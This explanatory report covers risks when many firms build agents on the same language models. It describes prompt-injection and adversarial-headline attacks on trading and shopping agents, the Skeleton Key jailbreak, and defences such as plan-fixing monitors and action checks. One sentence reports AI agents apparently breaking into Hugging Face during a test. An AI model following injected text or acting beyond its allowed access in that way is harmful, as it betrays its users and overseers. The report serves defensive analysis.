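More capable models were more correlated with each other, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four developers, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs from the same developer. The finding about developers is therefore weak, because only a very large effect would show up in three pairs.

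The researchers then built a simulated market for one share, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The language-model agents in each market all used the same model and traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. With each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the share's true value on average as language-model agents replaced noise traders. Ross and colleagues also report that the worst moments became more unstable.

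A market whose agents all use the same model can still price a stock fairly well if the agents read accurate information. But random traders are a weak baseline, and a comparison with a market whose agents use a mixture of models would better show the effect of sharing one.

### Agents that copy the crowd

Economists use "herding" to mean ignoring one's own information to follow other people, which is narrower than trading alike. Suppose each trader gets a private hint about whether a share is good, and each hint is right 70% of the time. Two traders have already bought, apparently because their hints were favorable, and a third gets an unfavorable one. Her hint cancels out one of theirs, but the other still makes it 70% likely that the share is good, so she buys too if the price hasn't risen. Everyone after her reasons the same way and buys regardless of their own hint, which economists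 call an information cascade. If the first two hints were both wrong, which happens 9% of the time when the share is bad, they all buy a bad share.

In a Federal Reserve staff study, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment of this kind with language models in place of financial professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'.

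This is good evidence that language models don't copy a crowd as readily as people do, at least in this setting. But it doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, because the experiment gives every trader a separate hint. Agents that read the same headline with the same model effectively get the same hint. If 1,000 of them reach the same judgement and each follows it 97% of the time, about 970 make the same trade without copying anyone.

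Other experiments suggest that shared inputs make agents more alike. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models company reports with and without an analyst's rating. With the rating, many models agreed with the analyst over 90% of the time on average. But commercial models such as GPT-5 generally agreed in the mid-80s to low 90s percent of the time even without seeing the rating, so it can explain only a small part of their agreement.

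In *One Size Fits None* (2026), access to web search led models to spread each client's money more widely. Search also made three of the four models give different clients more similar advice. The paper suggests that search drew the newer GPT models towards a common set of current products.

Models can also share a tendency to take too much risk. The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes a test in which the investment firm Elm Partners had four models bet on shares and bonds after reading newspaper front pages. All four built portfolios with a volatility of 20% to 40%, compared with a recommended 7% to 15%. Firms using any of these models could be forced to sell in the same downturn.

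Predicting a whole market from any one of these experiments would be unwise. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which simulated asset markets with language-model traders, concludes that outcomes can vary widely and that it is hard to know whether a price bubble will form.

### What fund portfolios show

The Straits Times also reports that portfolios have become more similar as investment firms adopt AI, citing Meng and Chen (2026). *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* reports a 42% rise in similarity between 2013 and 2024 in synthetic portfolios that the researchers generated to match the statistics of real ones. The newspaper incorrectly presents this as a finding from real holdings.

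The same paper is the source of a claim that profitable trading signals now lose half their value in 18 months instead of five to seven years. This is also a result of the model, which uses the formula

half-life = ln 2 / (natural decay rate + extra decay from AI trading)

With a natural decay rate of 0.012 a month and no AI trading, a signal's half-life is 0.693 / 0.012, or about 58 months. For the half-life to fall to 18 months, AI trading has to add about 0.0265 a month to the decay rate. Meng and Chen calculate this extra decay from assumptions about how many investors use AI and how closely their signals agree, and nobody has measured it by observing signals decay.

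*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a companion paper by Meng and Chen (2026), measures the similarity of real portfolios using the quarterly lists of holdings that large investment managers file with the American securities regulator. The measure is 0 for two managers with no shares in common and 1 if they hold the same shares in the same proportions. The average rose about 12%, from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 between late 2016 and the end of 2022. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 37.7% to 51.9%. During the pandemic in mid-2020, similarity briefly reached 0.131.

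The portfolios became more alike, but the cause is less certain. Index funds and the growth of a few huge companies could have had the same effect. Meng and Chen check for both, but they infer the use of AI from keywords in company filings, which are a more reliable sign that a company talks about AI than that it trades with it. The comparison also ends about a month after the release of ChatGPT, so it provides almost no evidence about agents built on language models.

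### A simulation of AI-managed wealth

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates a market in which agents manage money for ordinary investors. He first calculates how many independent investors the agents' views amount to when there are very many clients:

effective number = 1 / {(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]}

- h is the share of the variation in views that comes from clients' personal circumstances, set at 0.4.
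- c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all model providers, set at 0.48.
- H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. It is 0.66 if clients choose providers as chatbot users do, since one provider has 80.5% of chatbot use.

The result is 1 / (0.6 × 0.823), or about 2.0 independent investors. If every client used a different provider, H would be 0 and the number would rise only to 3.5.

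This doesn't independently confirm Ross and colleagues' result, because Kohli takes the 0.48 from their study. The value of h is an assumption that strongly affects the result. If personal circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation, the same formula would give about 6.1.

In the simulation, having so little diversity did not make market crashes worse. Kohli found that in the worst 1% of cases, agents managing 5% of the market caused the whole market to fall by about 1.4% over five days. Replacing today's providers with ten equally popular ones changed this figure by 0.2% of its value, well within the margin of error.

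This is because agents that change their view of one share usually move money between it and another. If all the agents come to prefer company A to company B, for example, they might sell $10 million of B and buy $10 million of A. B then falls, A rises and the average hardly moves. The average falls sharply only if the agents sell A and B together. In the simulation, they did so mostly because of automatic rules outside the model, which cut a client's holdings when prices become volatile or the client has lost more than 15%.

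Changing those rules was much more effective than changing models. Giving clients different settings reduced the worst market falls by 52%, and spreading trades over five days reduced them by 24%. Combining both with a limit on daily trading reduced them by 63%. Because the rules are part of the set-up, two firms with different base models but the same rules could still sell in the same hour.

Kohli concludes that model concentration causes crowding in individual shares instead. This is plausible, but his test gives it only modest support. With ten equal providers, the movements of shares relative to the market shrank by 1% when agents made small bets and by 5% when they made large ones, each with a margin of 3 points. Making advice more personal reduced these movements by 10% and 15%. Perhaps the number of providers matters little because his model assumes that they share nearly half of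 their views anyway.

Kohli also replayed past crashes in the shares of 20 large American companies, with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 39.7% fall of the 2020 crash by another 8.6 percentage points. In 2008 they made the final low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and started buying again before the bottom. The agents follow fixed equations and don't use a language model. The simulation also leaves out professional traders who might profit by buying what the agents sell, or by selling before they do.

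Funds with different models can still make the same trade, so *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) sensibly recommends measuring their trades rather than checking which models they use.

### One false story for every agent

An attacker can make agents sell together even if they would normally disagree. In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every agent eight market comments in each round, all stating that the share's stated value was 25% to 30% too high, with instructions to trade on a lower estimate. If the price is $100 and the true value is $120, an agent that follows the comments and cuts the value by 25%, to $90, sells a share that it should buy.

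When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 68%. When the comments were neutral, all three traded in the right direction every time.

The agents in each market again shared one model, but the attack worked with all three models, which come from two developers. A market that mixed the models would probably have been vulnerable too. However, the attacker controlled all the commentary in every round, which is far harder than planting one false article, and the researchers ran each condition only three times.

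Kohli's simulation shows when having several providers would help. He made the agents wrongly pessimistic for five days, first through one provider and then through all of them. The table gives the largest market fall this caused.

| Agents affected | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers (10% of agents) | 0.19% |
| Largest provider to businesses (40%) | 0.67% |
| Largest chatbot provider (80%) | 1.05% |
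| All providers | about 1.2–1.3% |

An exploit that works on only one model does over five times as much damage when 80% of agents use that model as when 10% do. The number of providers makes almost no difference if the exploit works on every model. Plain-language injections often worked on models from different developers in the earlier competitions, so the last row may be more realistic for a well-written false story.

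### Altered headlines

For *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built ten trading systems that used language models to judge whether news about a company was good or bad. All ten made money over a 14-month test ending in April 2025. The researchers then altered headlines in ways that readers would barely notice, by swapping letters for near-identical ones or by hiding extra text. According to The Straits Times, the changes fooled every system.

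In the worst case, manipulating the news about one stock on one day lowered a system's total return by about 18 percentage points. One day can matter this much because a bad trade affects later ones. For example, a system that should put 20% of its money into a stock that then rises by 90% loses 18 points if a false signal keeps it from buying. A typical loss could be much smaller. The worst-case figure also measures the victim's loss, not the change in the stock's price, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could have profited.

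For competing firms, it matters whether the same altered headline fooled all ten systems. Every system was fooled, but each could have been fooled by a different headline. To find out, someone would have to test every altered headline on every system and publish which headlines fooled which systems.

The ten systems were also less varied than they might seem. Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing AI systems, lists their models in its catalogue of attacks. Six are from OpenAI, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. Three others, such as FinBERT, specialise in finance, and the last is Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

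The shared weakness may also lie partly outside the models. Promptfoo says the attack affects both how the system judges the news and how it matches a headline to a company. A look-alike letter in a company's name could break that match regardless of which model then reads the headline. A program that converts unusual letters to ordinary ones and deletes hidden text would probably stop this attack for any model, but it would not stop a false story written in ordinary letters.

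The closest thing to a direct test is the experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which the same kind of false comments misled all three models. Those comments were ordinary text, so the result doesn't show whether one headline with look-alike letters or hidden text would also mislead several models.

Attacks like these predate trading agents built on language models. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) made one small change to a stream of market data, without tailoring it to any particular trading model, and tested it on three such models. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes an attack that misled stock-prediction programs by quoting an influential tweet and altering a word or two. Neither attack required access to the victim's model.

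### What has happened in real markets

All these attacks took place in simulations or controlled tests. None of the studies documents anyone moving a real market price by fooling language-model traders.

Traders who follow the same rules or hold similar positions can endanger a real market even without an attacker or a language model. Kohli recalls that before the crash of October 1987, investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under formulas that sold when prices fell. In August 2007, funds whose mathematical models had led them to similar positions sold those positions at the same time.

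False news has also moved real prices. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) gives the example of Farmland Partners, an American company whose share price fell after a false report. The people behind the report had already bet that the price would fall. They misled human readers, and an attacker might try the same with trading agents.

Little is known about how much money language-model agents control today. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help manage a portfolio. The investment writer Joachim Klement says in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* that AI-driven investing doesn't yet account for a major share of market activity. Kohli notes that large-scale data on agents' trades don't yet exist, so nobody can use real orders to check whether agents built on the same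 base model trade more alike than agents built on different ones.

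## Whether firms gain or lose by choosing the same model

Firms usually have good reason to choose the same model as their competitors, even though rivals that share a model can fail together. A kitchen shop that picks the model hardest to hijack lowers its own risk, even if it then shares that model's remaining weaknesses with its rivals. Security experts and economists have argued for over twenty years about how much such shared weaknesses matter. Some of the possible harm doesn't require an attacker.

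### Two firms and one better ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own method or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own method, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

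Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. These values are invented, but the calculation uses one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models of imperfect rankings, the Mallows model:

probability of a ranking = φ^(−d) / Z

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy of the method, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let φ be 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm. The best candidate then ranks first 57% of the time in a firm's own ranking and 60% in the algorithm's. The table shows the average value of each firm's hire, with firm A's first.

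| | B uses its own ranking | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own ranking | 62.07, 62.07 | 61.35, 64.08 |
| A uses the algorithm | 64.08, 61.35 | 61.94, 61.94 |

Firm A does better with the algorithm than with its own ranking, whether firm B uses its own ranking (64.08 instead of 62.07) or the algorithm (61.94 instead of 61.35). The same is true of B, so both adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with 61.94 instead of the 62.07 it would have had if both had used their own rankings.

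The algorithm helps whichever firm hires first, because the top candidate on the algorithm's list is worth 73.9 on average instead of 71.4. The second firm then has to take the runner-up on the same list, who is worth 50.0. With separate rankings, it would have used its own ranking of the remaining candidates and made a hire worth 52.7. The second firm's loss of 2.7 is larger than the first firm's gain of 2.5.

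Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some algorithm will have this effect, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, if two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the runner-up on that list.
- A firm that hires after its rival does better if the rival used a less accurate ranking.

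Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model. In the Plackett-Luce model, which is also standard, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The loss is also small, at about 0.2% in the example, and occurs only when the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is less accurate, using it isn't in both firms' interest, and if it is more accurate, sharing it raises the total. With different assumptions, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4%.

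The model fits agents that compete for something scarce, such as the last room in a hotel. It doesn't fit the two kitchen shops very well, because one shop can recommend a blender without preventing the other from recommending it too.

### Adding an attacker

A popular model has more users to test it and report flaws, and its developer has more money to fix them. But an exploit against it works against more firms. In *Diversity as defense*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, Kletnieks (2004) estimated that an attacker with a Windows exploit had an 86% chance of finding a target it worked on. If there were ten equally popular products and the attacker couldn't tell which one a target used, the chance would be 10%.

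A small invented model shows how these effects might balance. Suppose that n out of 100 kitchen shops use the same language model, and that the chance of someone finding an exploit for it in a given year is

yearly risk = 0.4 / n + 0.001 × n

The term 0.4 / n is the risk from flaws that testing has missed, and it halves when the number of users doubles. The term 0.001 × n is the risk from determined attackers, who try harder when there is more to gain. Assume for now that an exploit hits every shop that uses the model and no others.

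| Shops sharing the model | Yearly risk for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% |
| 5 | 8.5% |
| 20 | 4.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 10.4% |

Each additional shop lowers the risk until 20 shops use the model, and raises it after that. But if a shop's only alternative is a model that nobody else uses, switching to it is safer only when more than 400 shops share the popular one. In general, if the risk with n users is u / n + w × n, it is lowest at √(u / w) users, and sharing stops being safer than going alone at u / w users.

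All 100 shops therefore join the popular model, which is the right choice for each because its risk is 10.4% rather than 40.1%. Yet if they split equally among five models, each shop's risk would be 4.0%. All 100 would be hit in the same year about once in ten million years, compared with about once in ten years when they share one model. No shop can create this split by itself, because the first to leave the popular model would face a risk of 40.1%.

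The result depends heavily on assuming that an exploit works on only one model, but plain-language injections often worked on models from several developers in the competitions described earlier. If an exploit against one of the five models always worked on the other four, the attacker could gain from all 100 shops whichever model he studied. Each shop's risk would then be at least 0.4 / 20 + 0.001 × 100 = 12%, so dividing the shops among five models would make them less safe than sharing one.

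### The older dispute over operating systems

Security experts had much the same argument about Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that most of the world's computers were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time because they ran Microsoft's operating systems. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), they said adding Apple and Linux computers was like planting new strains of cotton to protect against the boll weevil, an insect pest. They also wanted governments to recognise that competition policy affects security, as the digital rights group EDRi reported at the time.

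The report was controversial, partly because the trade group that published it had competitors of Microsoft among its members. A common reply was that diversity is expensive, and Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, later agreed. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argues that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) adds that a company that uses both Windows and Linux has to watch for flaws in both.

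Schneier also argues in *Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security) that running two systems is little better than running one, since crops get their resilience from hundreds of varieties rather than two. He adds that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part. Suppose a company runs two systems, each with an independent 10% chance of a breach. The chance that both are breached is only 1%, but the chance that at least one is breached is 19%. If an intruder can reach the whole network from either system, running two instead of one nearly doubles the company's risk.

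These replies are mainly about diversity within one organisation. Two competing shops with different models each have only one model to defend, and fooling one shop's assistant doesn't give an attacker access to the other shop. The 19% matters more to a company with two systems, while the 1% matters more to someone worried about the whole market.

Critics also pointed out that diversity helps against only some attacks. It can slow a worm that spreads automatically, but a determined attacker can still study one chosen target. Securosis, a security research firm, gives the example of Stuxnet, which attacked obscure industrial software. Different programs can also contain the same kind of mistake. eWeek's *Theres More than One Monoculture* notes that the Morris worm of 1988 exploited a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets too much input overwrite part of a program's memory, and that programmers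 were still making it nearly two decades later. Prompt injection may be similar, since models from different developers have trouble telling data from instructions.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) proposed keeping the monoculture but automatically varying each copy. Many operating systems now do something like this by shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory, so an attack that relies on a fixed address fails on most machines. Language models are hard to vary in this way. Gupta and colleagues proved that re-coding a model's weights without changing its answers doesn't protect it from text attacks. Any variation that does protect it must change the model's responses to at least some inputs, so the firm has to test each version separately.

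Rosenzweig (2021) returned to the dispute in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, arguing that the risk was manageable for most systems but not for the American government's. The distinction is reasonable because the harm from simultaneous failure varies greatly between systems.

### The case against the alarm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that sharing an algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose. (Raghavan also co-wrote the hiring model above.) They mostly discuss hiring, where the most common objection is that a bad score from a shared algorithm could shut a person out of every job.

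They reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. With many algorithms, even a candidate whom they all rank second can end up without a job if each algorithm ranks a different person first.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that many algorithms would choose much better than one. The alternatives are rarely independent, because managers share biases and algorithms learn from overlapping data. Firms also have a reason to look for information that the shared algorithm lacks, because it can help them hire good people whom their rivals overlook. In a generalised version of the hiring model, in which firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible total.

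In their simulations of 1,000 candidates, firms had imperfect estimates of each candidate's value. Firms made the best hires when they all used a single algorithm that averaged their separate estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they all shared one unaveraged estimate. A single algorithm could also make discrimination easier to detect, because its ranking directly determines who gets hired.

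Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may stop trying new things. If every agent sees the same past results and picks whatever looks best, an option that does badly at first by chance may never be tried again. A good blender could disappear from every assistant's recommendations because its first few buyers happened to get faulty ones. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a population divided into groups that don't share results is more likely to discover which of two options is better. Real platforms reduce the problem by sometimes showing options that look worse.

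### Whether the defence covers exploits

The argument about jobs works because hiring a candidate takes her off the market. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it doesn't apply everywhere. Every film festival could give its best-actor award to the same person, so festivals that shared a ranking probably would exclude more actors. Exploits are like film awards because a seller who fools one shop's assistant can use the same text at the next, so the number of victims isn't fixed.

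Still, as in the earlier example of ten shops, the average number of victims doesn't have to rise when shops share a model. To show that sharing is harmful in itself, one has to explain why ten failures at once are worse than ten at different times. The reason is clear for trading agents, because many simultaneous orders move the price. The case is weaker for shops. A customer who compares two shops' recommendations might notice that one is odd, but not if both assistants have been fooled in the same way.

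Hedden and Raghavan also discuss the worry that a shared algorithm gives everyone "one big target" to game. They reply that a candidate who faces many algorithms may still choose one firm and game that firm's algorithm. An attacker, such as a seller who wants shops to recommend her blender, can do this too. But the size of the target matters more to her, because she gains from every additional shop that recommends the blender, whereas a candidate needs only one job.

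Combining several models can help against attacks. Suppose a shop scores each listing with five models and uses the average. A trick that adds 10 points on one model and nothing on the others raises the average by 2. A real improvement to the product that adds 3 points on every model raises the average by 3, so the seller gains more by improving the product. But if the trick works on all five models, it raises the average by the full 10 points, and averaging gives no protection.

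How the models are combined also matters. Hedden and Raghavan describe another combined algorithm that gives each candidate the highest score from any of its members. In one model of hiring, this algorithm picks only the best candidates as the number of members grows. It would be a poor choice against an attacking seller, who would need to fool only one of the five models to get a high score.

Competition probably protects customers less from exploits than from ordinary mistakes. A firm that hires better people than its rivals benefits from their work, but a shop whose assistant resists manipulation gains customers only if they can tell that it does. The point about detection applies better to exploits, since anyone who finds a flaw in a shared model has found it for every firm that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan's defence is strong for fair treatment in hiring but gives only limited reassurance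 about exploits.

### Getting accurate models that fail separately

A firm that fine-tunes a shared base model thoroughly may share fewer mistakes with its rivals than one that barely changes it. Bommasani and colleagues found no simple relationship between sharing a model and failing together, but the way of adapting the model did matter. For both images and text, models that were frozen except for a simple final layer failed together more often than models whose weights were all fine-tuned.

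Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether training can be designed to reduce joint failures. They consider several firms that must learn from the same dataset, such as banks deciding who should get a loan. Each firm needs an accurate rule, but the rules should rarely all be wrong about the same person.

The simplest method is to divide the data and train one rule on each part. If a rule trained on one part is wrong about a given applicant 10% of the time, three such rules are all wrong about her only 0.1% of the time. But each rule then learns from a third of the data, so the firms may need three times as much data to keep each rule as accurate as before.

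Training several rules on all the data with different random settings can also work, but only if the mistakes come from those settings and not from the data. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods whose verdict on a given person rarely changes when someone replaces the data with a new sample and keeps the random settings the same. For most datasets,

chance that all k rules are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

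Here q is the chance that one rule is wrong about the person, and ρ is a limit on how often the verdict changes with a new sample. q must be below 50%. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, then for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that five rules are all wrong is at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But training methods this stable need so much data that dividing the data is usually more efficient.

Neither method can make up for missing information. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 100 people contains nobody from that group about 37% of the time, and every rule may then be wrong about the group's members. The sample needs at least 459 people to bring this chance below 1%.

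A shared base model can cause the same problem. Suppose 10% of base models have a blind spot that makes each fine-tuned copy misjudge a certain listing 90% of the time, while the other 90% of base models never cause this mistake. The chance that five shops all misjudge the listing is

one shared base model: 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9%

five separate base models: (0.1 × 0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.0006%

Cohen and colleagues note that firms generally can't repair such a blind spot by repeating only the fine-tuning.

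Their guarantees also don't cover attacks, because they apply only to a person or listing chosen before training. An attacker can study the finished models and search for a listing that fools all of them. The theorem applies only to inputs that a single rule usually gets right. If the training method has a 99% chance of producing a rule with at most 1% errors, at least 96% of ordinary inputs meet this condition. The attacker can look for an exploit among the rest, or write a listing unlike anything in the data.

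## Fixing a flaw that many firms share

A firm that rents its base model can't repair a flaw in it. Suppose the first kitchen shop notices that its assistant recommends one blender far too often, and traces this to a sentence in the seller's listing. The shop can delete the listing the same afternoon, but protecting every other firm that uses the model takes longer:

1. The shop reproduces the failure, which may take dozens of runs because the model's answers vary.
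2. It finds the layer at fault. If the sentence fools the bare model but not another model in the same set-up, the base model is the likely cause.
3. It tells whoever controls that layer, such as the model's developer or the search company.
4. The developer blocks the known text with a filter and later retrains the model.
5. Every firm moves to the repaired version and checks that its own agent still works.

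### Who can change the model

When a developer hosts a model, one change can protect all its customers. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine with a prompt injection to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Part of the problem was in ordinary software, which is usually quicker to repair than a model.

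Customers of a hosted model can often stay on an old version. They have a good reason to, since an update can change what an agent does, as Google's update of Gemini did in the mock shop. The developer can still put a filter in front of the old version, but customers benefit from retraining only when they switch. The developer can force them to switch by retiring the old version.

When firms have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a repaired model but can't recall the old copies, and may not know who has them. A firm that fine-tuned the old model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one and test the result. An attacker can keep practising on the old weights indefinitely. But a firm that runs its own copy can add a filter or train the model against the attack without waiting for anyone else.

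The table uses invented numbers to show how much these differences might matter for 100 firms. In this example, the developer repairs the model within two weeks. In the second row, 40 firms stay on the old version until the developer retires it after six months. In the third row, a fifth of the firms that still have the flawed weights replace them each month.

| How firms get the model | Still exposed after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
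|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, updated for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hosted, old version available | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Downloaded | 80 | 51 | 26 | 7 |

### Why retraining gives no proof

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that current language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read, and concludes that this is a problem of architecture that a better system prompt can't remove. Programmers can't fix it with a line of code, as they could fix a shop's website that lets customers order a negative quantity and collect a refund. On the website, they could add a line that rejects any quantity below one, then show that no such order gets through.

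Retraining makes an attack succeed less often, but tests can't show that the success rate is zero. If an attack has a chance p of success each time, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

An attack that fails in all 1,000 tests could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%. If 10,000 shoppers' agents read the blender listing, the attack could work on about 30 of them.

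Even this estimate holds only for attacks like those tested. A developer that trains on the reported sentence may teach the model to recognise the wording rather than the trick behind it, and the seller will try other wordings. Adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, has broken many published defences, including twelve recent ones mentioned in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026).

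### Defences outside the model

A firm can instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool its model, and limit the damage when they do. This is especially useful against a shared flaw, because the firm doesn't have to wait for the developer to fix the model, and the defence still applies if the firm changes models.

One approach is to separate untrusted content from control. In the design that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses, a planner sees only the user's request and fixes the plan before the agent reads anything else. A monitor then blocks any tool call that isn't in the plan. For a customer who wants the quietest blender under £100, the plan might be:

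1. Search the shop for blenders.
2. Have a model read each listing and return only the price and the noise level, as numbers.
3. Let ordinary code remove blenders that cost £100 or more and pick the quietest of the rest.
4. Put it in the basket.

An instruction in a listing to email the customer's address to the seller now has no effect, because the agent's plan has no email step. This is true for every base model, including one with an undiscovered flaw.

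Stricter systems also track where each piece of data came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and Gordon, 2026) describes a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label that passes to anything computed from it. The software can then block data labeled untrusted from influencing certain actions. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on an agent written in this language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, or about 0.15%.

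Such rules, if strict, can block legitimate tasks. Paying an invoice, for example, means sending money to an account number that came from the invoice, so a rule against acting on outside data would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills. The size of this effect varies a lot between systems. CaMeL, an earlier system that also isolates untrusted content, completed only half as many tasks with its policy checks switched on. Garby and Gordon's agent, which always enforces its rules, did about as well as CaMeL with those checks off.

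Separation doesn't solve the original blender problem. If the seller gives a false noise level, the reading model passes it on, the code picks her blender, and every step still follows the plan. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this kind of attack judgment manipulation, because the listing sways the agent's choice without giving it a command. A firm would have to check the claim against other sources, which only partly worked in *SafeGEO*.

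Another approach is to check each action just before the agent carries it out. *AgentVisor* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted and intercepts its tool calls. It reports an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss of 1.45% in useful work. If the checker is also a language model, the text that fools the agent may fool it too. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges give better scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, according to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes*. Their study didn't involve attacks, but it is a reason not to build the agent and its checker on the same base model.

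*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 papers that propose or study defences. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that studies of defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so comparing AgentVisor's 0.65% with the 0.15% above would be a mistake. It concludes that these studies show partial risk reduction but no general solution.

Limits on permissions are cruder but easier to reason about. If every shopping agent can spend at most £200 a day, an exploit that fools 5,000 agents in one day costs their owners at most £1 million, whatever the attacker wrote. The limit caps the total damage, which matters most when many firms fail together, but it doesn't make the exploit less common.

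For larger sums, a person can confirm the action. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed in June 2026 that firms require human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a threshold, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. An attacker can get around a £100 threshold by making the agent place ten £90 orders, so the firm also needs a limit on the total. Ordinary software should produce the confirmation screen and show the actual order, because an attacker can make the agent leave the harmful part out of a summary it writes. Most scenarios in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena required attackers to do this.

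Approval also takes time, and someone who has to click "yes" fifty times a day will probably stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. More firms now need to decide which actions those are. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in the October survey of British finance, 46% of full respondents had deployed agents that can act by themselves within set limits, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy.

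### How the news reaches competitors

Most large developers accept private reports of security flaws and ask the finder not to publish until they have had time to respond. This works well when one company can fix the flaw, but a flaw that affects several developers' models is harder to handle because someone has to tell them all.

In April and May 2024, Microsoft found that a jailbreak called Skeleton Key worked on seven models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The jailbreak gets a model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing to give them. Microsoft told the other developers privately and published its findings on June 26. By then it had added protection for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud service and changed its own Copilot assistants. One of the seven models was Llama 3, whose weights anyone could download. Microsoft's changes to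 Azure didn't protect firms running their own copies of Llama 3, which had to add a filter themselves.

Rivals can also agree to share such information routinely. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of model developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The kitchen shops aren't members, so they would hear about a flaw only if a developer told them.

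Public competitions such as the Arena are another channel, because their replay tests show which attacks work on whose models. Government institutes can test several companies' models before release, so they are well placed to notice when one attack works on all of them. They have to be careful about whom they tell, since a list of such attacks would be very valuable to a criminal.

A shop's incentive to report a flaw depends on who can fix it. If only the developer can, the shop has to report it to protect itself, which also benefits its rivals. If the shop can block the attack with its own filter, it may prefer to keep quiet while its rivals' assistants go on recommending bad blenders.

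Incident reports reach supervisors more slowly. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, the model repository, disclosed a break-in, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that about ten weeks later, on September 30, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cited such incidents when it urged firms to prepare for AI-related cyber risks. A general warning can still be useful after that long, but a warning about a working exploit has to arrive within days to be of much use.

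### What supervisors check

Financial supervisors have long worried about firms that depend on the same supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets European authorities directly oversee the most important technology suppliers to financial firms. They had designated 19 such suppliers by July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, which describes the British regime as a version of the same idea.

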